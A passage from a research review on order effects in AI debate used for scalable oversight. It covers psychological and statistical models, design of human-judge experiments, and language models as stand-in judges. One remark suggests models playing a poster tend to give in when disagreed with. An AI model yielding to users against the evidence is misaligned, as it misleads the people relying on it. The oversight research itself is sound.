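These results count against the prediction that people switch to step-by-step updating when a case is complex. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge a whole case build a single story from it, and that a story depends more on how the events fit together than on which lawyer mentioned them first. They also concede that their case may not have been complex enough to force anyone to update step by step.

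How often experimenters ask for a judgment seems to affect how people respond to evidence, but the direction of the effect varies. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of real cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and lay people. A piece of evidence had a stronger effect when participants had first given an opinion on an opposing piece than when they had only read it. Legal professionals showed this bias and ordinary order effects no less than lay people did. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Yearsley and Pothos in which frequent interim judgments instead made people less likely to move away from their initial view of a suspect.

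Polling judges after every turn of an AI debate may change the beliefs the poll is meant to measure. The detective-story judges voted only once, at the end. A predictor fitted to judges who stated a belief after each turn could forecast strong recency for them when the actual effect is primacy.

### Delay and weak opposing cases

According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, Miller and Campbell (1959) edited the transcript of a trial over a defective vaporizer, putting all the plaintiff's material into one block and all the defendant's into another. Some participants received the two blocks back to back, and others received them a week apart. Some gave their opinion immediately after the second block, and others a week later.

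| Gap between the sides | Opinion given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Immediately | No clear order effect |
| None | A week later | Primacy |
| A week | Immediately | Recency |
| A week | A week later | No clear order effect |

Forgetting explains the recency effect well. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so when a week separates the two sides, the first has faded while the second is still fresh. When both sides are a week old, they have faded almost equally, and any advantage from going first can show. Judges of AI debates usually read both sides and vote in one sitting, as in the top row of the table. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a large order gap in either direction, though it suggests that a panel reading a long debate over several days could behave differently.

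*When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments on how confidence changes after people hear both sides of a dispute. People who had heard the prosecution could become more confident of guilt after hearing a weak defence. Order had little effect in the comparison that Wojciechowski and colleagues quote, where the estimated probability of guilt was 0.72 when a strong prosecution came before a weak defence and 0.75 when it came after.

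The belief-adjustment formulas above can't produce the backfire, because evidence against a claim never raises S. McKenzie and colleagues explain it with a reference point, the strength a case must reach before it helps its own side. Suppose belief in guilt is 0.70 after the prosecution, and the listener expects a defence strength of at least 0.3. A defence of strength 0.1 falls short by 0.2, and the listener treats the shortfall as evidence of guilt, so belief rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.76. Barnett and colleagues describe similar reasoning, but their listener makes an inference about the speaker instead of applying a psychological threshold.

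An argument's strength depends on what the judge expects, so a forecaster who scores each text separately and subtracts one score from the other would miss cases in which a side would have done better to say nothing.

### Order effects from quantum probability

Trueblood and Busemeyer (2011) proposed a model that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics but does not assume that the brain relies on quantum physics. The model represents a belief as an arrow, and the probability of guilt depends on how far the arrow points in the "guilty" directions. When one side speaks, the judge takes that side's viewpoint, which rotates the axes, and the part of the arrow that conflicts with the speech is then removed. Changing the order of these steps changes where the arrow ends up, so order effects follow from the mathematics itself. The most recent viewpoint has the greatest influence.

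In a test of the model, 291 students read short criminal cases and estimated the probability of guilt before any evidence, after one side and after both. The prosecution and defence could each be weak or strong. The average starting estimate was 46%, and all four combinations of strength showed recency.

The results also allow a rough check of the belief-adjustment model. The estimates after the first side measure how strong each case was by itself. The product rule then predicts the order effect without using the final estimates.

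| Prosecution | Defence | Guilt, prosecution last | Guilt, defence last | Observed difference | Predicted by belief adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 62% | 52% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Weak | Strong | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 14 points |
| Strong | Weak | 78% | 69% | 9 points | 10 points |
| Strong | Strong | 69% | 54% | 15 points | 25 points |

The predicted order effects have the right direction every time, and their average size is close to the real average. But the real effects vary less than the predicted ones, and the prediction is 10 points too high when both cases are strong.

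The quantum model did better, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points using four fitted numbers, one for each type of evidence. A version of belief adjustment that averages the old belief with the new evidence also had four fitted numbers, but its typical error was about 8 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the quantum model's advantage, because the adding version described above also fitted well once its strengths were adjusted to all the data. Trueblood and Busemeyer needed a further experiment with extreme evidence to separate the quantum model from the adding version, and the results favoured the quantum model.

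A good fit to a dozen averages is limited evidence for models this flexible. *The cost of asking* tested how answering one question changes the answer to the next, in four experiments with a total of 868 people, and found that the quantum and belief-adjustment models could both broadly fit the results. An ordinary Bayesian model with fewer parameters than the quantum one can also produce some order effects. In this model, described in *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021), each question prompts respondents to reflect on their beliefs, and a prior belief that the two questions are related is enough to make the order matter.

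Quantum models make one precise prediction, called the QQ equality. When people answer two yes-or-no questions, the share who give the same answer to both should not depend on which question came first. The Bayesian model doesn't always satisfy this equality, so surveys can help decide between the two models. But the equality concerns the order of questions, whereas a debate judge hears two arguments and answers one question. For debates, the quantum model would need a fitted rotation for each new text, and its success with the student cases is little help in finding one.

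### A paired-comparison model with an order term

Statisticians would usually start with the votes and leave the judge's thoughts out of it. The Bradley–Terry model, long used to rank players from the results of their matches, gives each competitor a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. Adding a term for position, much like a home advantage in football, gives:

logit P(A wins) = strength(A) − strength(B) + g·z

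The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The variable z is +1 when the judge reads A first and −1 when the judge reads A second, so a positive g favours the first speaker. The model outputs a persuasion probability directly, so it needs no separate rule for turning belief into votes.

In the running example, A wins 65% of verdicts when it goes first and 45% when it goes second. The logits of these win rates are 0.62 and −0.20. Their average, 0.21, is the strength difference, and half their difference (first minus second), 0.41, is g. If we treat the final beliefs in the two-speech belief-adjustment example as vote shares, that example has a strength difference of zero and a g of −0.75.

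Working in logits keeps forecasts below 100%, which a fixed bonus could exceed. When g is 0.41, two equally strong sides have an order gap of 20 points. If one side is ahead by 3 on the logit scale, the same g moves its chance of winning only from 93% to 97%, a gap of 4 points. If the model is right, order matters most in close debates, which researchers can test.

The model can't recover g from debates that judges saw in only one order. Suppose all the judges had read A first and 65% had voted for A. We could then work out that the strength difference and g add up to 0.62, but not how large each one is. Each row of this table fits those verdicts perfectly.

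| Assumed g | Implied strength difference | Forecast for A when second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 0.41 | 0.21 | 45% |
| 1.00 | −0.38 | 20% |

Recruiting more judges makes the 65% estimate more precise but doesn't show which row is correct. Adding other debates in a single order doesn't help by itself either, because each has its own unknown strength difference. The four detective stories have the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by showing each debate in both orders, or by choosing the opening side at random in a large number of debates, though random choice gives only an average g.

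Using one g for every debate is also a strong assumption. The experiments on response mode and delay suggest that g should vary with how judges answer and how long they wait. A forecaster can let g depend on such features, or on the length and closeness of the debate, but each addition requires more debates judged in both orders. Giving each text a single strength score is another simplification. It does no harm when each text meets only one opponent, since only the difference in strength matters, but it could fail when researchers reuse a text against a new opponent with a better reply.

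### What each model needs and what would refute it

| Model | What researchers must estimate | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian judge | A starting belief and a likelihood ratio for each text | A reliable order gap when judges know that the order carries no information |
| Belief adjustment | A starting belief, the strength of each text, the sensitivities a and b, and a rule for turning belief into votes | With constant sensitivities, a first-speaker advantage among judges who update after each speech |
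| Quantum probability | A starting state and a rotation for each text, plus a rule for votes | Final judgments that the fitted rotations fail to forecast; in surveys, a failure of the QQ equality |
| Paired comparison with an order term | A strength difference for each debate and a shared g | Values of g that differ between debates by more than chance |

A single order-swapped pair can't test the paired-comparison model. The pair provides two vote shares and the model has two unknowns, so the model always fits. Two pairs with the same g provide four shares for three unknowns, which leaves one check on the model, and each further pair with that g adds another.

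The belief-adjustment model's parameters are harder to estimate from verdicts alone, because many combinations of starting belief, strength and sensitivity produce the same two vote shares. Trueblood and Busemeyer could estimate the strengths because their participants gave an opinion halfway through. In Qiao and Lagnado's first experiment, participants who gave just one opinion between the two sides showed no reliable order effect at the end. Asking for an opinion during a debate could still influence the verdict. Wojciechowski and colleagues found that evidence had a stronger effect on people who had already given an opinion on an opposing piece of evidence. Researchers could avoid this by showing single speeches to a separate group of judges, but they would need to recruit more people.

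The paired-comparison model is the better baseline for AI debates, mainly because it uses verdicts that researchers would collect anyway. The psychological models are more useful for identifying what might make g larger, smaller or negative. For instance, if judges state a belief after every point, it is reasonable to lower the forecast of g before seeing any verdicts. None of the models can estimate how strong a text is before anyone has judged it, so forecasting a new debate also requires a way to estimate strength from the text itself.

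## Collecting human verdicts in both orders

To estimate an order gap, or to check a forecast of one, researchers need two comparable groups of people to judge the same texts in opposite orders. This amounts to a small randomised trial in which the treatment is the position of the texts:

1. Generate the debates and fix their wording.
2. Make a second version of each debate by exchanging the two sides within every round.
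3. Run the predictor on both versions and store its forecasts.
4. Publish a plan, known as a preregistration, that states how many people will take part, which responses the researchers will exclude and how they will analyse the rest.
5. Ask each judge which answer they currently believe, how confident they are and what they know about the subject.
6. Assign the judge at random to one version and show its turns one at a time.
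7. Record the verdict and the judge's confidence in it.

With random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance in knowledge, patience and prior belief, so a difference in verdicts too large to be chance must come from the order. Judges state their belief before they get a version, so researchers can also split those who already believe A evenly between the two versions.

### Swapping the texts or running the debate again

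Researchers can test the effect of argument order in two ways. They can show judges the finished texts in reverse order, which isolates the effect of presentation. Or they can rerun the debate with the other side opening, which in a sequential debate also changes what the debaters say.

*When Order Matters* (2026) takes the second approach with language models that discuss a question in turn and settle it by majority vote. A strong model influenced the answer more when it spoke before two weaker ones than after them, and the group was also more accurate. But the weaker models had read the strong model's argument only when it spoke first, so they wrote different things in the two orders. The result reflects the whole procedure, and we can't tell from it how a reader would respond to the same words in a new order.

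Running the debate again with the other side opening measures only the sum of two effects, that of reading order and that of having the last reply. Suppose A wins 50% of verdicts when it opens a sequential debate and 60% when B opens a new one. The last reply may add 10 points for whoever gets it, with reading order having no effect. Or the last reply may add 20 points while readers favour the first text by 10. A developer who plans to use sequential debate might only want the total, in which case running the debate again is the right experiment. It requires several runs per question, since a model rarely writes the same debate twice.

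Swapping the texts of a sequential debate doesn't work well. If researchers swapped the holiday debate, the judge would read Bob's point about expedited service before anyone had mentioned a passport. Alice would then raise the passport problem as though he had said nothing. Bob would look odd and Alice evasive, so a change in the verdict could come from either impression.

In a simultaneous debate, Alice raises the passport in round one while Bob praises the beaches. In round two, Bob answers the passport point and Alice answers the beach point. Both replies come after the claims they address, whichever side the judge reads first within a round. Swapping the order can still cause problems, for example when a debater writes "my opponent opened by claiming". Researchers can tell the debaters not to mention the order, then have someone read both versions of every debate and discard the pairs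 that don't make sense. They should do this before collecting any verdicts.

### How earlier studies handled position

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, who argued about short stories that the judge could not read. The correct answer was randomly assigned to debater A or debater B. They gave their opening statements simultaneously, but A spoke before B in later rounds. The judge also asked questions and decided when to stop, so the transcript depended on the judge. Random assignment kept position from favouring the correct answer on average, but researchers could not take a finished debate from this format and show it to new judges in both orders.

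Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used simultaneous debates between models on similar questions. Each model judge read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. For human judges, they randomised the position of the answers. They report little positional bias among people who read debates, and more among people who saw only the question and the two answers.

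This is some evidence against a large order gap in people, but the judges' high accuracy limited how large a gap could appear. Human judges were right in 88% of debates, so if the two orders were equally common, the largest possible gap was between 100% accuracy in one order and 76% in the other. The study also collected only four to eight judgements per question under each protocol, too few to measure the gap for any single debate.

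Swapping the order of the arguments in that study also changed the debaters' labels and the order of the answers, because the first speaker was always called Debater A and always defended the answer listed as A. A judge who preferred the letter A would therefore look the same as one who preferred the first speaker. Researchers can avoid this by giving the debaters neutral names that stay with their texts and by randomising the order of the answers on the voting screen independently of the speaking order.

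Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only language models as judges. Their transcripts always put Alice's arguments before Bob's, and they randomised which of the two debaters had the correct answer. To test the reverse order, they generated new debates instead of reordering the old ones, so their comparison includes the ordinary variation between generated debates. Judging both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy, and they concluded that randomising the position is enough.

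That advice works for getting an unbiased average at half the cost, but not for testing a predictor of order gaps, because the average hides them. Kenton and colleagues also reported how often judges chose the first or second answer overall, which would reveal a general preference for one position. But if order favoured the first speaker in half the debates and the second speaker by as much in the other half, the two effects would cancel out in that figure. Researchers need to record which version each judge read and report the verdicts for each version separately.

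### What judges already believe and know

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a language model's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their probabilities. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final probability. Half also received guidelines that the model had written for checking its answer.

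The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants finished at 74% without the guidelines and 73% with them, so they did no better than if they had copied every answer from the model. Their confidence in the model's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. That is plausible, but every participant saw the model's answer before doing the research, so we don't know how much of the rise came from seeing it.

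The same paper reanalyses a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.5 turns with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and accuracy was highest when participants hadn't talked to it at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern did not appear for questions about long fictional stories, where outside knowledge doesn't help.

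A judge who votes from prior knowledge will give the same verdict in both orders, which shrinks the measured order effect. If 40% of judges do this and the rest have an order gap of 30 points, the gap for the whole group is only 18 points. A predictor that correctly forecast 30 points for uninformed judges would then look badly wrong, and researchers couldn't tell why without a record of what the judges knew.

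Asking judges about the specific claim is probably more useful than asking about their general background. In the main analysis by Recchia and colleagues, medical, legal and constructed-language experience did not reliably predict how much probability participants gave to the correct answer. The questions were chosen to be hard for non-experts, so that result may not hold for easier ones. A prior answer also lets researchers see which judges changed their answers, which final verdicts alone would not show. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream beliefs went from right to wrong in 8.6% of cases after a debate and 22.9% after a consultancy.

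Judges also shouldn't know which answer the debating model would give if asked directly, since they might defer to that answer in both orders. Reading arguments for both answers may reduce this deference. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, described in the extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025), arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

Researchers can check whether asking for a prior answer changes the order gap by skipping the question for a random quarter of judges, although in a small sample this will reveal only a large difference. The question may be unnecessary for fictional material, since judges in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran started with between 45% and 55% confidence in 91% of cases.

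Confidence after the debate is more clearly worth recording. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Changing the order might also lower a judge's confidence without changing the verdict, so recording confidence could reveal an effect that doesn't show in the verdicts.

### How many judges one debate needs

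Sample sizes usually aim for a 5% significance level and 80% power. This means that the test would report a gap in 5% of trials if order had no effect, and would detect a real gap of the stated size in 80% of them. If p₁ and p₂ are A's persuasion probabilities in the two orders and p̄ is their average, the number of judges needed for each order is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

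The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. In the running example, with shares of 65% and 45%, p̄ is 0.55. The first term in the brackets is 1.38 and the second is 0.58. The square of their sum is 3.84, and dividing that by 0.20² gives 96 judges per order.

The last column of the table uses the base payment of $4.50 per person from the detective-story study by Liu and colleagues. It leaves out bonuses and platform fees.

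| A's share when first and second | Order gap | Judges per order | Base pay for both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 30 points | 42 | $380 |
| 65% and 45% | 20 points | 96 | $860 |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | about 390 | $3,500 |
| 57.5% and 52.5% | 5 points | about 1,550 | $14,000 |

Detecting an order gap half as large takes roughly four times as many judges, so a sample large enough for another purpose may be much too small for this one. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 in each of ten groups, to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and judges' prior beliefs. With 20 judges per order, a study of one debate would have 80% power only if the order gap were at least about 43 points.

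Researchers also need to recruit a few extra people to make up for exclusions. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 participants for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words per minute. At that exclusion rate, a study that needs 96 usable verdicts per order should recruit about 104 people for each.

### Many debates or many judges

A predictor has to work on more than one debate, and few teams can pay for hundreds of judges on each. Liu and colleagues planned for five judges on each debate with a rhetorical device. With five judges per version, the order gap for one closely matched debate would have a standard error of √(0.25/5 + 0.25/5), or about 32 percentage points, and its 95% interval would extend about 62 points in each direction.

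In the running example, a sample of five judges per version would show the 20-point gap in the wrong direction about one time in six and no gap about one time in five. This noise also limits even a perfect predictor's score.

A set of such debates can still give a good estimate of the average gap. The table compares four ways of allocating 1,000 verdicts across closely matched debates. It uses an invented figure of 15 points for the standard deviation of the true gap across debates. The last column gives the approximate chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the gaps vary.

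| Debates | Judges per version | Standard error, one debate's gap | Standard error, average gap | Chance of detecting that gaps vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 32 points | 3.5 points | 44% |
| 50 | 10 | 22 points | 3.8 points | 61% |
| 20 | 25 | 14 points | 4.6 points | 77% |
| 5 | 100 | 7 points | 7.4 points | 79% |

With 100 debates, the study estimates the average gap most precisely but has less than an even chance of detecting differences between gaps. With five debates, it measures each gap fairly well, but a predictor could rank them correctly by luck. Designs between these extremes, perhaps 20 to 50 debates with 10 to 25 judges per version, seem best for a first test of a predictor. If the true gaps vary less than this example assumes, researchers will need more judges per debate.

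The results of Recchia and colleagues are another reason not to rely on a handful of debates. In their main model, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. Those figures describe the probability people gave to the correct answer, so order gaps may behave differently. But if order gaps vary similarly between debates, the results of a five-debate study will mostly reflect which debates were chosen.

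### One debate per person or several

Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate so that one debate could not influence the verdict on another. This simplifies the analysis, but researchers have to recruit and instruct a new person for every verdict. Khan and colleagues instead collected 953 judgements from 21 people in their main test.

Verdicts from the same person are not independent, because someone who tends to favour the first speaker will probably do so repeatedly. If each person gives k verdicts and any two of them have correlation r, the variance of the average gap grows by a factor of about 1 + (k − 1)r. If r were 0.1, then 953 verdicts from 21 people would carry about as much information on the average gap as one verdict each from 175 people. The true correlation could be much lower, but researchers can't estimate it well from so few judges.

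Experienced judges may also differ from the people originally recruited. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. This is a reasonable way to find good judges, but in an order experiment it could remove the people most affected by order. Judges who side with the first speaker will disagree with one another whenever they read the debate in different orders.

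If researchers have each person judge several debates, the debates should be unrelated, and no one should see both versions of the same debate. Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story, to keep information from leaking between debates. They also told judges the correct answer after each debate to help them improve. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training. An order experiment should also withhold feedback, since a judge who learns that the first speaker was right three times in a row may start voting by position.

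Giving each person only one debate is safer when the aim is to forecast how a new judge will vote. A compromise is to give each person three or four debates in random order and check whether argument order has the same effect on their first verdicts as on their later ones.

### Fixing the rules and forecasts in advance

Exclusion rules can reintroduce bias that random assignment removed. Suppose one version of a debate opens with a dull text and more people skim it. A rule against fast readers will then exclude more people from that version, and the remaining groups will no longer be comparable. Researchers should therefore check whether judges understand the task before showing them a version. If a check must come later, researchers should report how many people it removed from each order and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

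The plan should also state when recruitment will stop. Recchia and colleagues preregistered two waves of participants. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received the guidelines did significantly worse on all three main measures, including accuracy (72% against 74%). There was no significant difference in the second wave or in the two waves combined. A team free to stop after the first wave could have published a finding that the guidelines do harm.

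The team should protect the forecasts in the same way, because a researcher who has seen the verdicts can keep changing a prompt until the forecasts match them. Before recruitment begins, the team should store the exact texts, the predictor's version and settings, and one probability for each version of each debate. If a language model gives different probabilities across runs, the team has to decide beforehand how many runs to average. Posting a dated copy in a public registry lets other people confirm that nothing changed.

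Published verdicts are less suitable for this test because a language model trained after their release may have seen the results. The judges' responses released by Liu and colleagues and the data from Carro and colleagues are still useful for developing a predictor. A clean test needs new debates and forecasts stored before the first judge votes.

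## Forecasts made by language models

To record forecasts before any judge votes, researchers need a predictor that works from the text alone. A language model can read both sides' arguments and produce a forecast within seconds. Researchers can ask it to vote as a judge would or to predict how other people will vote. They can also ask a debating model how likely it is to win, or train a model on past human verdicts.

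| Method | Question to the model | Usual route to a probability | Data needed besides the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in judge | Which side do you vote for? | Share of votes over many runs | Profiles of the judges, if the forecast is for a particular population |
| Observer | How will these judges vote? | A stated percentage, or the model's token probabilities | A description of the judges and of what they see |
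| Debater | How likely are you to win? | A stated percentage | A description of the judges |
| Trained predictor | None, or the observer's question | The output of a fitted formula | Human verdicts on other debates |

Only the trained predictor needs human verdicts before it can make a forecast, but researchers need verdicts to check any of them.

### From an answer to a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one, but the percentage it gives may have little to do with how often the event happens. For example, a model might write "70%" wherever it would otherwise write "probably".

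Researchers can also ask the model for a vote many times and count the answers. On a closely balanced debate, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 with 100. The larger problem is that the model's answers vary because it picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, while people's verdicts vary because they know and believe different things. In the running example, 65% of judges vote for A when they read A first, but a model that rates A slightly stronger might vote for A in all 100 runs, which would give a forecast of 100%.

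Giving each run a different judge profile restores some of the variation between people. The profile can have a large effect, as it did when Carro and colleagues assigned a model a true or a false general belief. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the mix of profiles, and researchers need to know how common each belief is among the real judges.

Researchers can avoid the repeated runs by using token probabilities. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. If the model has to reply with only "A" or "B", researchers can read off the probability of each. With 0.60 on "A", 0.30 on "B" and the rest on other tokens, the forecast for A is 0.60/0.90, or 67%. Many companies don't give users access to these probabilities. The method also works poorly when a model reasons in writing first, because it has usually settled on one side by the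 time it answers, and the probability is close to 0 or 1. Researchers then still have to average over many runs.

### How well stand-in judges match people

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested language models as stand-in judges on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters give a delta symbol to replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models read each reply separately, in the role of the poster, and answered yes or no to whether it had changed their view.

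The models were wrong on 41% to 46% of the replies, where guessing would be wrong on 50%. Chen and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Half the replies in this data had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50% however often a model predicts success, and kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1. The scores ran from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, or from 54% to 59% accuracy. GPT-5.5 is a far more capable model, but its accuracy was only five percentage points higher.

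Repeated sampling would have added little. The team ran every judgement three times at a low temperature, and GPT-5.5 gave the same answer all three times for 90% of the replies. Pooling different models may not help much either, because the models shared many errors. Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people, with kappa for the pairs ranging from 0.19 to 0.55.

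### Role-play or observation

The models also differed widely in how often they predicted that a reply would change someone's mind. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite predicted success for about 80% of replies and GLM-4.7 for about 33%, while the true share was 50%.

Chen and colleagues then asked the models to predict, as outside observers rather than as the poster, whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models answered yes less often, and all eight now underestimated how many replies had succeeded. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite went from accepting 80% of replies to accepting 20%. Its error rate barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%, because it wrongly accepted fewer unsuccessful replies but wrongly rejected more successful ones.

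Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and tends to give in, as models often do when a user disagrees with them. The observers' caution may also have been sensible, because their instructions didn't mention that half the replies had succeeded, and most replies on an ordinary forum presumably fail.

A forecaster can use a modest number of human verdicts to correct forecasts that are too high or too low on average. If observers predict 20% success and people report 50%, the forecasts need to go up. This adjustment doesn't help a model tell persuasive arguments from unpersuasive ones, which models did badly under both versions of the question.

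The switch matters less directly for a debate, because the judge has to pick one side and a general readiness to give in can't raise both sides' chances. That readiness might still favour whichever side the model read last, so researchers comparing the two questions on debates should do so separately for each order.

### Cues that sway people and models

To find out what the models were responding to, Chen and colleagues examined how features of the text related to success, separately for people and for the eight models combined. The table gives odds ratios from the role-play version. An odds ratio above 1 means that success was more likely when the text had more of that feature, after adjusting for the other features.

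| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply shares fewer words with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no reliable effect) |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 (no reliable effect) | 0.90 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 (no reliable effect) | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

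People and models agreed most about length. AI debates usually have word limits, which remove much of the variation in length, so a model used in place of human judges could match them better on forum replies than it would on debates.

People and models differed most clearly on new material. Replies that used different vocabulary did better with people and worse with models. This might matter for order, because what counts as new depends on what the judge has already read. If people reward a second speaker for saying something new and a model penalizes it, the model could predict the wrong sign for the order gap. This is a conjecture, since nobody in this experiment read two competing arguments.

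Chen and colleagues also conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone succeeded with people 42% of the time and with models 24%. But only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The evidence on new material is more solid because it draws on the whole data set.

The study can't show whether a model's probabilities are accurate, because the models answered only yes or no. The team also derived a score from 0 to 100 for the amount of belief change, but another model produced it by reading the written justifications, and nobody compared it with how often people changed their minds. The study also used only one reply at a time, so there was no order to swap.

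### An earlier result that looks better

Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* that models perform about as well as people at related tasks. They used debates from debate.org, a now-closed website where users argued in rounds and other users voted. The main test covered 833 political debates with 4,871 votes. The models had to identify whether the side for or against the proposition made the more convincing arguments, or whether the two sides tied.

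GPT-4 matched the majority vote in 60.5% of debates, about as often as individual voters did (60.7%). The other models did much worse, and Llama 2, at 25%, fell below the 33% expected from guessing.

A second test used 751 votes on debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. The models predicted which side each voter agreed with after the debate, based on its text and the voter's demographic details. GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.9% for crowd workers.

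| | Chen and colleagues | Rescala and colleagues, better arguments | Rescala and colleagues, one voter's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | One reply to a post | A whole debate | A whole debate and a voter profile |
| Target | One poster's decision | The majority's answer | One voter's answer |
| Accuracy of guessing | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Best single model | 59% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| Human comparison | None | 60.7% (one voter) | 39.9% (crowd workers) |

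The two papers seem to contradict each other mainly because they compare models with different things. Chen and colleagues measured how far models were from perfect agreement, while Rescala and colleagues measured how far they were from another fallible person, so a model can do poorly by the first standard and still match people by the second.

Single verdicts are also hard to predict. The most popular answer in each debate matched 60.7% of these votes, so no method that gives one answer per debate could have matched more. GPT-5.5's 59% accuracy on individual posters might therefore be closer to the achievable limit than "slight agreement" suggests. We can't tell, because Chen and colleagues didn't ask any people to make the same predictions. Forecasting a persuasion probability avoids part of the difficulty of predicting single verdicts, because a forecast of 60% can be exactly right about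 a group even if its members are hard to predict individually.

Crowd workers were easy to beat on the second test. Rescala and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model to predict which side voters agreed with before the debate, using their demographics and their opinions on other issues. Without seeing the debates, this model was right 55% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. On familiar political questions, knowing a judge's demographics and other opinions seems to help more than having a language model read the arguments. The pattern could well reverse for obscure technical questions or invented detective stories, where judges have few prior opinions.

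Combining the four language models' predictions of a voter's view after the debate raised accuracy to 47%. The gain may have come from the models making different mistakes, since most pairs of models agreed only slightly when predicting the views voters held before the debate. Chen and colleagues found a larger overlap between models, which would leave less to gain from combining them.

These results don't measure the effect of order either, because each debate had only one order. The team also cut the ends off long debates to fit the models' length limits, so the models sometimes missed closing rounds that the voters could read.

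### Screening AI debates with models

Liu and colleagues come closer to the intended use, because they collected verdicts from people and from models on the same AI-written debates. They used six models to filter the debates. The models judged the plain debate for each story, then every version in which one side used a rhetorical device. The team kept a version if at least one model switched to the side with the device and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version and tested that.

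People who read the versions that passed shifted towards the side with the device by 8.6 points on average. Nobody read the versions that failed, so we can't tell whether the models had picked out the debates that would mislead people. If the failed versions would also have moved verdicts by 8.6 points, the screening added nothing and the devices alone caused the shift. If they would have moved verdicts by only 1 point, the screening was very informative.

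Testing the filter requires an unscreened comparison group. Researchers could generate a large set of versions, have the models judge all of them, and show people a random sample of those that passed and those that failed. They would need many human judges, because if each group's estimate were only as precise as the original one, the study would have 80% power only if the shifts differed by about 11 points or more.

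A version could also pass the filter by chance. The comparison used only one verdict from each model on the plain debate, and a nearly undecided model might switch its verdict on a second reading even if the debate were unchanged. With six models, and new attempts whenever a version failed, some switches were probably accidental.

The models' votes would have been poor direct forecasts of people's votes. By a count of the published decisions, the models chose the first speaker in the four plain debates 9 times out of 24 (38%), while people did so 51 times out of 72 (71%). In the versions with a device, the models chose the first speaker 65% of the time when that side had the device and 15% when the other side had it. This is a shift of 25 points, measured in the same way as the 8.6 points for people. The models' figure is inflated because the team used these same verdicts to choose which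 versions to keep. The comparison on plain debates doesn't have this problem, but it covers only four texts.

The choice of model would have mattered a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed its verdict in 4 of the 64 versions with a device, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 24.

The models were asked which side was more likely to be arguing for the true answer, not which side people would choose, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well observers can predict human judgments. Liu and colleagues had preregistered a comparison between human and model judges but dropped it as less central to the paper. Their released data would allow a first attempt at that comparison, and asking new models to predict people's choices on the same 68 texts would cost very little.

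### Asking the debaters

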